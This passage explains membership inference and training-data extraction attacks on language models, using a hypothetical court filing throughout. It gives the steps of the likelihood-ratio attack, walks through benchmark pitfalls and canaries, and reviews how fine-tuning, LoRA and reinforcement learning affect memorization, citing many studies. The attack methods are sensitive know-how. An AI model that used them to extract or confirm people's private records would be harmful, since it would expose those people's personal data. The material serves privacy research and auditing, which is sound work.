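A model that never discloses anything about Ruth Averill may still predict her filing slightly better than it would have without training on it. Membership inference attacks are tests for that difference. The attacker already has the filing and needs the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Anyone can compute these with a downloaded model, but if the model is behind a company's interface, the attacker can get them only if the company returns them.

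### Low loss as a sign of membership

The simplest attack computes the model's loss on a text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is below a threshold. Training on a text lowers its loss, but the loss depends much more on how predictable the text is. A standard court form that the model never saw might have a loss of 1, while Averill's account of her seizure might have a loss of 2.5 even after training. Any threshold high enough to flag her account would also flag the form.

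Several attacks try to correct for predictability using only the target model. Al Sahili and colleagues give the formulas for three common ones:

- The zlib score, which researchers also used to rank GPT-2's samples, divides the text's log probability by its size after ordinary file compression.
- Min-K% averages the log probabilities of only the K percent of tokens that the model found least likely. The idea is that a model which has memorized a text should do fairly well even on its hardest tokens. With K at 20, the score for Averill's 1,000-token filing would depend on 200 tokens, probably including her house number and few of the stock phrases.
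- Min-K%++ also adjusts for the position of each token. It subtracts the mean log probability over the vocabulary at that position and divides by the standard deviation. A token with a probability of 0.1 then counts for more where the probabilities were spread over many tokens than where one other token had nearly all of it.

Wei and colleagues tested these attacks on the largest Hubble model, which has 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The texts were passages from little-downloaded books, each with a randomly assigned number of copies. The table gives each attack's AUC:

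| Copies in training | Loss and Min-K% | zlib | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.530 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.551 | 0.620 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.813 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.949 |

When a passage appeared once in the training data, the best attack picked it over a passage that wasn't in the data in 54.5 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 for guessing. When passages appeared 64 times, all the attacks were nearly always right.

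### Benchmarks that measured the date

The same kinds of attack once seemed to work much better. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) puts the AUCs in earlier studies at around 0.8. In those studies, researchers usually didn't know exactly what was in the training data, so they used dates to separate members from non-members. The widely used WikiMIA benchmark, for example, treated Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members.

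Text from after 2023 mentions events, people and years that are absent from an older model's training data, so its loss is higher for reasons unrelated to membership. An attack can therefore score well on a benchmark that uses such text as non-members just by telling old text from new. In mid-2024, after researchers had proposed more than ten new attacks within a few months, *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) criticized their evaluation methods. As Al Sahili and colleagues summarize the critique, a simple classifier that only counted the words in each text could separate members from non-members almost perfectly on benchmarks of this kind, without querying the model.

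*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (M. Duan et al., 2024) avoided the problem by taking members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. Most attacks then did little better than guessing. But this benchmark may have been too hard. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) reports that it kept non-members even if up to 80 percent of their 13-token runs also occurred in the training data. The benchmark counts an attack as wrong if it gives such a text a high score, even though the model may have trained on most of the text's wording.

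Shi and colleagues built a stricter benchmark from the public training data of OLMo 2. They limited the overlap to 20 percent and matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A word-counting classifier scored 0.50, no better than chance, at telling the two groups apart. The best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68 across all stages of training, but much of this came from curated maths problems. On ordinary pretraining text, the zlib score, which had the best average among attacks that need no labelled examples, reached 0.59. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, some attacks' AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

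Anyone testing Averill's filing could make the same mistake by comparing it with newer filings from the same court. New judges, employers and statutes would make those filings harder for the model to predict than hers, so hers would seem to be in the training data whether or not it was. A better comparison would use filings that date from the same years as hers but that the court never put online.

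### The likelihood-ratio attack

A better correction for predictability is to find out what loss this particular text would have if the model had not trained on it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early attacks applied one threshold to every example and that calibrating the threshold to each example greatly improves them. The best-known attack of this kind is LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed. Applied to Averill's filing, it works like this:

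1. Collect a large pool of texts similar to the target model's training data, and add the filing to it.
2. Train many reference models with the target's design, each on a random half of the pool. About half of them will have trained on the filing.
3. Compute every reference model's loss on the filing. This gives one group of losses from models that trained on it and another from models that did not.
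4. Fit a distribution, such as a bell curve, to each group.
5. Compute the target model's loss s on the filing, and divide the height of the first curve at s by the height of the second: Λ = p_in(s) / p_out(s).
6. Declare the filing a member if Λ exceeds a threshold, chosen so that only a small share of known non-members exceed it.

The same reference models can serve for every text in the pool, so the attacker doesn't need a new set for each one.

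Suppose the models that trained on the filing have an average loss of 2.28 on it, the others average 2.30, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the target's loss is 2.27, Λ is about 2.7, meaning that loss is 2.7 times as likely if the filing was in the training data. This is only modest evidence that it was.

If every text had two curves one standard deviation apart, as in this example, the attack's AUC would be about 0.76. AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including lenient ones that would flag half of all non-members, but someone who wants to make an accusation needs a strict threshold. In the example, a threshold that flags 0.1 percent of non-members (the false-positive rate) would flag only about 1.8 percent of members (the true-positive rate).

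Carlini and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent or lower. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure, and LiRA was about ten times as powerful. AUC can even rank attacks in the wrong order. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives an example from an image classifier. An attack with one threshold for all images had an AUC of 0.60, and a version of LiRA that takes less computation, using only reference models that did not train on the image, had 0.56. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the single-threshold attack caught 0.1 percent of members, no better than guessing, and this version of LiRA caught 3.3 percent.

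### Strong attacks on models trained for one epoch

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, to see how well this compute-intensive attack could work with ample resources. The first section discusses another version of their study.

Each target model trained for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly recommended for getting the most from a fixed amount of computation. The AUC was highest for the model with 85 million parameters, at 0.699, and lowest for the one with 489 million, at 0.547. The largest model scored 0.553. Adding reference models soon made little difference. Increasing the number that had trained on each text from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2 percent.

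When the researchers kept the training set at about 8.3 million texts and varied only model size, larger models were consistently more vulnerable. This suggests that the attack would be weaker against models trained on more text per parameter. Many recent models are trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, such as the 8-billion-parameter model in the capacity example, which had 1,875.

Training on the same documents repeatedly helped the attack more than anything else the researchers tried. The two-epoch experiment in the first section, on a model with 44 million parameters, was one example. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth. At the strictest thresholds, however, the attack on the 44-million-parameter model did slightly worse after the second epoch than after the first.

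### The same filing, a different answer

An attack with a stable average can still be unreliable for a particular text. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same roughly 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the batches. They then attacked each copy using the same reference models.

The AUC hardly changed between copies, at 0.752 ± 0.007. But at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the decisions for about 18 percent of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. If Averill's filing were one of these, the attack would classify it as a member in only about half of the training runs, though it was in the data every time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, about 15 percent of the attack's correct detections were of this kind and depended on chance in a single training run.

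Timing may be part of the reason. In the 140-million-parameter model, texts from the last part of training were easier to detect, so a new batch order changes which texts are exposed. Longer texts and texts with more distinctive words also tended to be easier to detect.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily the attack detected a text and how easily the model would reproduce it. This makes sense, because detection depends on how much training changed the text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability ended up.

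Membership scores are more useful for checking text that someone has already extracted. Al Sahili and colleagues took GPT-Neo's most probable answer to each of 1,000 prompts from the extraction challenge and tried to separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. The model's own probability for the answer gave an AUC between 0.83 and 0.88, depending on the sampling method, and the best score gave 0.88 to 0.91. An attacker with outputs from many documents could use such scores to decide which ones to trust. Al Sahili and colleagues did not test whether a score could pick the true version of one paragraph from hundreds of similar ones, which someone would need to do to extract Averill's account.

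### When most candidates are not members

Whether to believe an accusation also depends on how common members are among the candidates. If π is the share of candidates that are members, the share of accusations that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates.

Suppose someone screens a million court filings, 1,000 of which were in the training data, using an attack with a true-positive rate of 1 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The attack flags 10 of the 1,000 filings that were in the training data and 999 of the 999,000 that were not. Only 10 of the 1,009 flagged filings, or about 1 percent, were in the training data.

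Averill would be testing a single filing, so for her π is the probability, before the test, that the filing is a member. If she sets π at 50 percent because she knows that crawlers often visit the court's site, a positive result from the same attack raises the probability to 91 percent. But the attack misses 99 of every 100 members, so a negative result would leave the probability at almost exactly 50 percent.

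Jebreel and Sánchez reassessed LiRA after changing two assumptions that had favoured the attacker. They attacked classifiers of images and shopping records, using 256 reference models. They trained the target models with ordinary measures against overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. They also set the attack's threshold using only the reference models, because a real attacker can't see how the target scores its own members and non-members.

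On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs, the original attack correctly identified 10.3 percent of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The measures against overfitting reduced this to 2.7 percent. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced it to 0.5 percent.

The threshold also transferred poorly. With the measures against overfitting in place, a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent gave 0.033 percent on average. Precision was then about 91 percent if one candidate in ten was a member, and 67 percent if one in 100 was. The examples LiRA flagged at such strict thresholds also varied a lot between runs, although its ranking of examples by vulnerability was more stable.

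The attack's success closely followed the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. For a road-sign classifier with a ratio of 1.01, LiRA did no better than guessing at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. A language model trained for one pass over a huge corpus should also have a ratio close to 1, since it has had little chance to overfit. The classifier results are therefore consistent with the weak results for language models, but they can't be used to predict how weak an attack on a particular language model would be.

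### One exposure in an official training run

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a single exposure in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion. They kept the developer's data in its original order but replaced 0.135 percent of the tokens with one document from each of 7,814 pairs, chosen by coin flip. The documents in each pair were matched on source, length and difficulty. The developer's released model had trained on the same data without the insertions, so it was a nearly perfect reference, better than any real attacker would have.

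The main results cover 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. The model saw each inserted document once, and a search of the training data had found no overlap of 40 words or more.

One exposure lowered the loss by an average of 0.022 per token, compared with the document left out. The inserted document improved more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs, so the effect is real, but it is tiny. A reduction of 0.022 per token makes a 50-token passage about three times as probable, so a passage that started at 10⁻³⁵ would still be far too improbable to extract.

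With the nearly perfect reference, the attack reached an AUC of 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it identified 3.8 percent of members, or 8.8 percent when the researchers also adjusted for how noisy each document's score was. At the 3.8 percent detection rate, 79 percent of the documents it flagged would be members if half of the candidates were, but fewer than 1 percent would be if one in 500 candidates were.

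Results depend heavily on the reference model. Loss alone gave an AUC of 0.519. Comparing the model with its own released checkpoint from before this stage gave 0.603, and comparing it with a model trained on the same data in a different order gave 0.745. An outsider can make the last comparison only if the developer has published the training data. *Gap-K%* (2026) points out that attackers lack access to the pretraining data distribution for most commercial models, and that reference models are costly in any case.

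When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of document, the attack caught 52 percent of forum posts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, but only 5.5 percent of full scientific papers. Training had a similar average effect on both, but the papers' scores varied much more for other reasons, which hid the effect. Averill's two-page filing, with its standard wording, may be more like a forum post than a scientific paper. If so, an attacker with a close reference model and a good supply of unseen filings from the same court might have a reasonable chance of detecting it. Nobody has tried this with court filings. The advantage of forum posts also shrank in the finished assistant. After the developer's full post-training, the AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745 for forum posts and from 0.767 to 0.697 for all documents together.

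### Mistaking similar documents for the same one

Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and training on it also improved the model's predictions of papers it had never seen. The loss on those unseen papers fell by about 0.042 per token, nearly twice the 0.023 that Banaei and colleagues attribute to training on a particular paper. Similarly, a model trained on hundreds of other complaints from Averill's court would predict hers better, even if hers was not among them. An attacker who compared that model with one that had seen none of those complaints could easily conclude that her filing was in the data. The attacker could catch the mistake by comparing her filing with unseen filings from the same court, because the loss on those would have fallen too.

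Banaei and colleagues also scored the documents at 24 points during training. Documents inserted early had a large effect at first, because the learning rate was still high, but at most 21 percent of that effect remained at the end. Documents inserted late had a much smaller initial effect, but 82 percent of it remained. The two differences nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable in the final model. This differs from the results of Hayes and colleagues and from Hubble, where late exposures had a larger lasting effect. The learning rate may explain the difference, since it fell to zero in the OLMo run but only to a tenth of its peak in Hubble.

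Detection also improved with more copies. For scientific papers, the share of members detected at a false-positive rate of 1 percent rose from 6 percent with one exposure to 14 percent with two, 41 percent with four and 79 percent with eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs.

### Testing a whole collection

Evidence that is too weak for one document can be strong for a group, because the random variation between documents averages out. In the OLMo experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 times its standard deviation. The number of matched pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting such an effect, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, is about

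n = ((1.645 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

or 13 pairs after rounding up. (The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent.) With the model retrained in a different order as the reference, 14 pairs would be enough. With the earlier checkpoint, it would take 87.

A docket site could use this test to find out whether a developer had trained on its filings, if it had published a random half of them and kept the rest offline. A positive result would make it more likely that Averill's filing was in the data, but it wouldn't show that the crawler had collected her page.

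The test fails if the two groups are not comparable. Banaei and colleagues tested 13 scientific papers that were not in the model's training data, using forum posts as the non-members. The test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Adding documents doesn't fix this, because a systematic difference between the groups does not average out.

### Planting a canary

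A publisher can avoid the problem of finding comparable documents by planting a canary, an artificial text meant only to be detected later. Suppose Averill's lawyer had generated 1,000 random strings, picked one at random to print at the foot of the filing and kept the other 999 secret. If a model never trained on the filing, the printed string would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The lawyer could calculate that chance without reference models, and differences in date or subject would not matter.

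A test with a reliable false-positive rate can still miss most members, and a single exposure to a canary may have too small an effect to detect. In the fine-tuning experiment on near-duplicates described earlier, the membership attack did only a little better than guessing on canaries with one copy. Banaei and colleagues also inserted some artificial texts, including random tokens. On average, training changed the loss on these more than twice as much as on real documents. The AUC was still only 0.645, because scores on random text varied widely between training runs.

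Repeating a canary across many pages would make it easier to detect, though deduplication might then remove a long one. Someone has to plant the canary before the crawler arrives, so it is too late to do this for a filing that is already online.

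## How fine-tuning on user data changes the risk

Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model on 2,000 employment filings, including Ruth Averill's. The data set still contains only one copy of her filing, but the firm makes three passes over the data in batches of 16. The table compares this with a single exposure in pretraining, using the number of updates in the shorter Hubble runs.

| | Pretraining | The firm's fine-tuning |
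|---|---|---|
| Exposures of the filing | 1 | 3 |
| Its share of a batch, if all texts are equally long | 1/1,024 | 1/16 |
| Updates in the whole run | 48,000 | 375 |
| Average number of updates after the last exposure | about 24,000 | about 62 |

In the simplest form of training, with the same learning rate, each exposure would count 64 times as much as in pretraining. Adam reduces this factor because it scales down large gradients. Small batches have larger gradients because random differences between texts cancel out less. If those differences dominate, the factor is about √64, or 8.

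Developers also tend to fine-tune with lower learning rates. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL with a peak rate of 0.00002, a twentieth of the peak in the Hubble runs. At that rate, the filing's three exposures would change the weights about 1.2 times (3 × 8/20) as much as one exposure at the peak of pretraining. This rough estimate suggests that the biggest difference between fine-tuning and pretraining is how little training follows to overwrite the filing.

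Most experiments resemble a company tuning a model on its own records. A chatbot provider may instead tune a shared model on many users' chats, or use their ratings in reinforcement learning. There is much less evidence about these two practices.

### Detecting one document in a company's data

Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for three epochs on about 3,000 short descriptions of drug side effects, averaging 36 tokens each. The study used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to some of them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the tuned matrix is

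W = W₀ + α · BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling factor. The rank r sets how many numbers the developer trains, which is r · (d + k). A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, but LoRA with a rank of 16 trains only 131,072 numbers for it.

Savine then compared each text's probability under the tuned model with its probability under the original Llama 2. This membership attack had an AUC between 0.68 and 0.83. It worked better when the developer adapted the value matrices, which determine what information the model takes from earlier tokens, than the query matrices, which help determine which tokens it draws on. A higher rank also made texts easier to detect, up to a rank of about 50.

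In the OLMo 2 pretraining experiment, an attacker using an earlier checkpoint of the same model as the reference achieved an AUC of 0.603 after one exposure. This is only loosely comparable to Savine's result, because Savine's texts were seen three times and were much shorter.

Updating all the weights exposes the data much more. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, tuned three models on 10,000 passages of BBC news, each 128 tokens long, for up to three epochs. Their attack also uses the pretrained model as its reference, but it looks only at tokens that the tuned model fails to predict. The table shows the share of members it detected at a false-positive rate of 1 percent:

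| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

In a separate test, Ilić and colleagues attacked GPT-2 XL after each epoch, or pass over the articles, of full fine-tuning. At the same false-positive rate, the attack detected 54.1 percent of members after the first epoch and 90.2 percent after the third. In the OLMo 2 experiment, an attacker with a nearly perfect reference model detected only 3.8 percent after one exposure. The models and texts differ, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap, but one pass over a small data set can be enough to reveal membership.

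If Averill thinks there is an even chance that the firm used her filing, a positive result at the one-epoch rates would raise the probability to 98 percent. In a screen of a large archive where one filing in 500 was a member, only 10 percent of the flagged filings would be members. The attack might also work less well on a text as long as hers. The members it missed averaged 430 tokens, compared with 354 for all members, and her filing has about 1,000.

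An outsider needs token probabilities and a copy of the model that the firm started from, which is easy to get if that model is public. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) collects fifteen membership attacks on models tuned with LoRA and refines six of them by using the pretrained model.

### How much protection LoRA gives

The table shows a large advantage for LoRA that shrinks with model size, from a 55-fold reduction in detection for the smallest model to about a sixfold reduction for Llama 2. Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA configuration, with a rank of 16, but Savine's results show that the rank and the choice of matrices both matter.

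Part of the advantage may come from learning less overall. Wang and Li (2025, *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*) compared the two methods on scientific papers from 2023, using GPT-2 models that predate the papers. They trained for ten epochs and varied the number of copies of each text from 1 to 20 while keeping the data set size constant. They then generated 1,000 unprompted outputs from each model and used plagiarism-detection software to compare them with the training data.

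The software flagged more than half of the outputs as paraphrases of training text after full fine-tuning with 20 copies, but almost none after LoRA with any number of copies. However, full fine-tuning also scored highest on the researchers' measure of how well the models had learned the task. The researchers used the same learning rate for both methods, although developers often use a higher one for LoRA. A developer who raised LoRA's learning rate or trained longer to close the performance gap might lose some of the protection.

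With full fine-tuning, outputs nearly identical to a training text began to appear at five copies, or 50 exposures. With one copy, or ten exposures, none of the 1,000 outputs came that close. This is weak reassurance for Averill, because an attacker who already has the start of her filing could do much better than someone sampling without a prompt.

### Extracting text with a prefix

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fully fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on at most 5,000 samples for up to eight epochs. They then gave the models the first 12 to 20 tokens of training samples and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 20 exactly. On average, Pythia 2.8B completed 12.2 percent of the samples, Pythia 12B 21.8 percent and Llama 3 70B 25.7 percent.

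Much of this memorization happened in the first few epochs, often before the model reached its best performance on new text. So a firm that ends training as soon as performance on new filings stops improving can still have a model that reproduces some of the filings it was trained on.

These percentages include passages that the models could have completed without training on them, which is a real concern when suffixes are only 20 tokens long. The researchers found that medical phrases, questions and lists of names were among the most often memorized, and suggest that repetitive wording may be why. In Averill's filing, the stock clauses would probably be easier to extract than the mention of the seizure.

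In Savine's study, the decoding method affected how much of one sentence a fine-tuned Llama 2 model reproduced. The sentence, about two patients with a drug reaction, appeared 16 times in the fine-tuning data. Given the first half, the model reproduced the whole second half when sampled at a very low temperature, which makes it nearly always choose the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it got only a short fragment right. The sentence comes from published medical literature, so it may also have been in Llama 2's pretraining data.

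### Names in hospital records

The experiment closest to fine-tuning on a company's confidential files used real patient records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) worked with 26,306 discharge summaries and 2,553 pathology reports from a Munich hospital. They tuned Llama 3.2 1B for 10 to 25 epochs with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory. The model learned to write follow-up plans from the summaries and to extract structured information from the pathology reports. Neither task required it to output a patient's name.

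The researchers then prompted the models with the 50 tokens that came before a name. With greedy decoding, the original Llama model produced one correct name from the discharge summaries, and the tuned models averaged 0.8 correct names over several runs. Neither the original nor the tuned models produced any name from the pathology reports.

When the prompt also contained the name's first letter, the original model was right 25 times and the tuned models averaged about 46, though this varied widely between runs. The number of different names hardly changed, at 15 for the original model and 14 for the tuned ones, so tuning mainly made the models repeat the same few names more often.

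The study also shows that a raw count of correct names can overstate how much a model leaks from its fine-tuning data. On a set of synthetic financial documents, the tuned model produced 3,601 correct names, but the original model had produced 3,402 before any tuning on those documents.

Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often they could extract it. This doesn't contradict the controlled experiments on copies, because a common surname can occur in hundreds of different sentences even if no sentence repeats. But the learning rate had a clear effect. The model memorized names in the document headers, which were among the most frequent in the data, only when the researchers raised the rate about tenfold.

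### Copying from the question or recalling from memory

The hospital models may have leaked little partly because of the training format. In supervised fine-tuning for chat, each example pairs an input, such as a user's message, with a target response. Developers usually compute the loss only on the response, so the model is not trained to predict the input's words.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, examines how this format affects memorization. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions into categories. They added 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a random four-digit reference code that the model had to include in its response. In some runs the question also contained the code, and in others the researchers blanked it out of the question.

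After training, the researchers removed the code from the question and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. The true code typically ranked first after 16 appearances in training if the question had omitted it then, but ranked little better than chance even after 64 appearances if the question had included it. The model had learned to copy the code from the question, so predicting it required little memorization. When the researchers put a different code in the question, the model copied that one every time.

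The format therefore matters a lot for Averill. If she tells a chatbot about her epilepsy and it repeats the word in its answer, a model tuned on this chat can predict "epilepsy" by copying it from her message. But if a support agent's reply includes a case number that her message did not contain, the model can predict that number only by memorizing it. If the law firm trains its model on the plain text of the filings, the format offers no protection, because every token counts towards the loss.

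### One appearance in one epoch

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested exactly one exposure. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, for one epoch on 10,000 examples in batches of 32. In most examples, the task was to find a button or field in a screenshot. In the canaries, it was to type a reference code that the researchers had blanked out of the screenshot. They then measured where the true code ranked among 20,000 candidates.

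| Appearances of the canary | Typical rank | Typical rank with other canaries repeated 8 or 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,160th | about 160th |
| 2 | about 20th | 1st |

Guessing would rank the true code about 10,000th out of 20,000 on average, so its rank of 1,160th shows that one appearance had a clear effect. The effect was still far too small for extraction, because there are about 8.8 trillion possible codes of this form and the same proportional rank would leave roughly 500 billion ahead of the true one. The risk would be greater with fewer possible answers. If a single exposure moved Averill's diagnosis up by the same proportion in a list of 1,000, it would rank about 58th.

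This calculation treats a diagnosis like a random code. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against this and note that facts about a person may behave differently from codes. Their results compare training conditions and do not measure the extraction risk for real private records.

The right-hand column shows that a record's risk depends on what else is in the data. Adding canaries with more copies made the codes that appeared only once or twice more probable, even though the canaries containing those rare codes were unchanged. The repeated examples may have taught the model to connect a screenshot with a hidden code, and so helped it learn the rare ones.

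Timing mattered too. In the bank experiment, the researchers placed all eight appearances of a canary in the first, middle or last fifth of the run. They did this once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell towards the end:

| Position in training | Typical rank, constant rate | Typical rank, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | about 780th | about 23rd |
| Middle fifth | about 23rd | about 35th |
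| Last fifth | 1st | about 4,000th |

With a constant learning rate, the last examples left the strongest trace because little training followed them, but with a falling rate, the updates were already tiny by the time training reached those examples. This supports the earlier explanation of why late exposures had a stronger effect in the Hubble pretraining runs but not in the OLMo run, where the rate fell to zero. A firm that doesn't know its learning-rate schedule cannot tell whether the first or the last filings in its data are at greater risk.

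### Other people's records in the same data

Borkar and colleagues studied the same dependence with real email addresses. They inserted addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL for three epochs in batches of 8. They then prompted the model with 25,000 ten-token snippets of unrelated web text and searched the outputs for addresses from the training data. An attacker could do the same without knowing anything about the addresses' owners.

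A model tuned on half of the addresses produced 57 of them, and a model tuned on all of them produced 283. Having more addresses to find explains only part of the increase, because the number extracted from the first tenth of the addresses rose more than sevenfold as more of the others were added to the training data. The trend was also statistically significant after one epoch, so the models must have produced some of the addresses after a single exposure.

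Some of these addresses may have been correct guesses. Many company email addresses consist of a first and last name at the employer's domain, and a model that has seen enough of them can combine common names to make new ones. The examples that Borkar and colleagues print also include generated addresses that were not in the training data. The researchers could measure how much guessing contributed by holding some real addresses out of training and counting how many the models still produced.

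The researchers also tracked when each address became extractable. Many became extractable only after the model had trained on later text, a pattern they call assisted memorization. They found 177 such cases over five runs. When they removed later text that contained the names in those addresses and repeated that part of training, all but 10 stopped being extractable. This fits both explanations, because seeing "averill" in other records could help a model either recall Ruth Averill's address or guess it.

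Removing records from the fine-tuning data can also expose others. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and found new addresses in the outputs. They needed four rounds before the same prompts produced none. The newly exposed addresses had already been unusually probable under the first model.

### A shared model tuned on many users' chats

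A provider's data set can be much larger than the law firm's. Suppose a provider tunes a model for one epoch on 10 million chats, in batches of 1,024, which takes about 9,800 updates. Each chat would make up about the same share of its batch as a document does in pretraining, but far less training would follow it. Anyone can query a public chatbot, while the firm might limit access to its own lawyers.

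Ilić and colleagues found that their attack weakened only gradually as the training set grew from 10,000 to 250,000 texts. Nobody can safely extend that trend to millions of chats. The attack also needs token probabilities, which a user of a commercial chatbot often can't get.

When a model is fine-tuned on chats, an attacker can also test for a person's data rather than a specific document. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) describes attacks that determine whether a model's fine-tuning data included a particular user's texts. The attacker needs only a few samples of that person's writing, which need not come from the training data. On some data sets, the attacks were almost always right. Users were most vulnerable if their writing was unusual, their texts shared recognizable features, or they had contributed a large share of the data.

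A user with hundreds of chats in the data is therefore easier to detect than someone with one. Averill might discuss her dismissal, her seizures and her lawyer's letters in chat after chat. Each chat could be a unique document, so deduplication would remove none of them, but the model would still be trained on the same facts many times in different wordings. In the biography experiments described earlier, varied wording also helped models answer direct questions about people.

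None of these experiments tested a commercial chatbot that its provider had tuned on real users' chats. The work at OpenAI comes closest in method, but its canaries were artificial and its data sets had only about 10,000 examples.

A provider's terms for Averill's type of account, along with her settings, determine whether it may train on her chats. Terms can change, so she has to check the current version. Even if the terms allow training, her chats may not have entered a data set, and she would not know how many epochs the provider used or whether it filtered out names and health information first.

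### Reinforcement learning from feedback

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The score often comes from a reward model, which the developer trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. A user's message can serve as the prompt, but the model is not trained to predict its words. If Averill's chat serves only as a prompt, the training mainly affects the model's replies. A reply could still repeat her diagnosis, and a high score would make that reply more likely.

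The limited evidence suggests that models memorize little during reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues describe a 2024 study that found minimal evidence that the model memorized either the reward model's data or the data used in reinforcement learning. However, the model retained most of the text it had memorized in earlier fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues note that there has been little research on the subject and that nobody can yet predict which memorized texts a model will retain.

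A provider can also add highly rated chats to its supervised fine-tuning data. It then trains the model to reproduce the responses in those chats word for word, so the results for supervised fine-tuning apply.

Reinforcement learning may also make previously memorized data easier to extract. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports this effect for Enron email addresses, in tests that included both requests for a named employee's address and general requests for addresses. The facts used for reinforcement learning were harmless, so a developer who checked only the new data for private information would not have seen the problem.

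### What fine-tuning does to pretraining documents

Fine-tuning can hide memorized pretraining text from users, weaken the model's memory of it, or make it easier to extract.

The DFM Decoder model, which Barmina and colleagues compared with its predecessor Comma, shows how hiding memorized text can be mistaken for weakening the memorization. After further training on mostly Danish text, long matches with the original English corpus fell by a factor of about nine in unprompted outputs, but by only about a sixth when the prompt was the start of a training document. The model had mostly stopped writing that kind of English text unprompted, but could still reproduce much of it when given a document's opening. A third of the further training data came from the original corpus, which may have refreshed the model's memory.

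Chat tuning could hide text in a similar way. Given the opening of Averill's filing, a base model generates a continuation, while an assistant may summarize the passage or ask what the user needs. An audit that tests only the assistant's ordinary replies could therefore miss text to which the model still assigns high probability.

There is also evidence that post-training actually weakens memorization. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents that the model had seen once became harder to detect after the developer's full post-training, but they were still detectable.

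The evidence that fine-tuning can make a model output old pretraining text is less direct. Earlier researchers had made a chatbot reveal pretraining data by fine-tuning it on data chosen for that purpose. Borkar and colleagues argue that assisted memorization shows the same can happen with ordinary data. In their experiment, though, the addresses and the later text that made them extractable were part of the same fine-tuning run. An address that the model saw a few hundred updates ago has had much less time to be forgotten than a page from the middle of pretraining.

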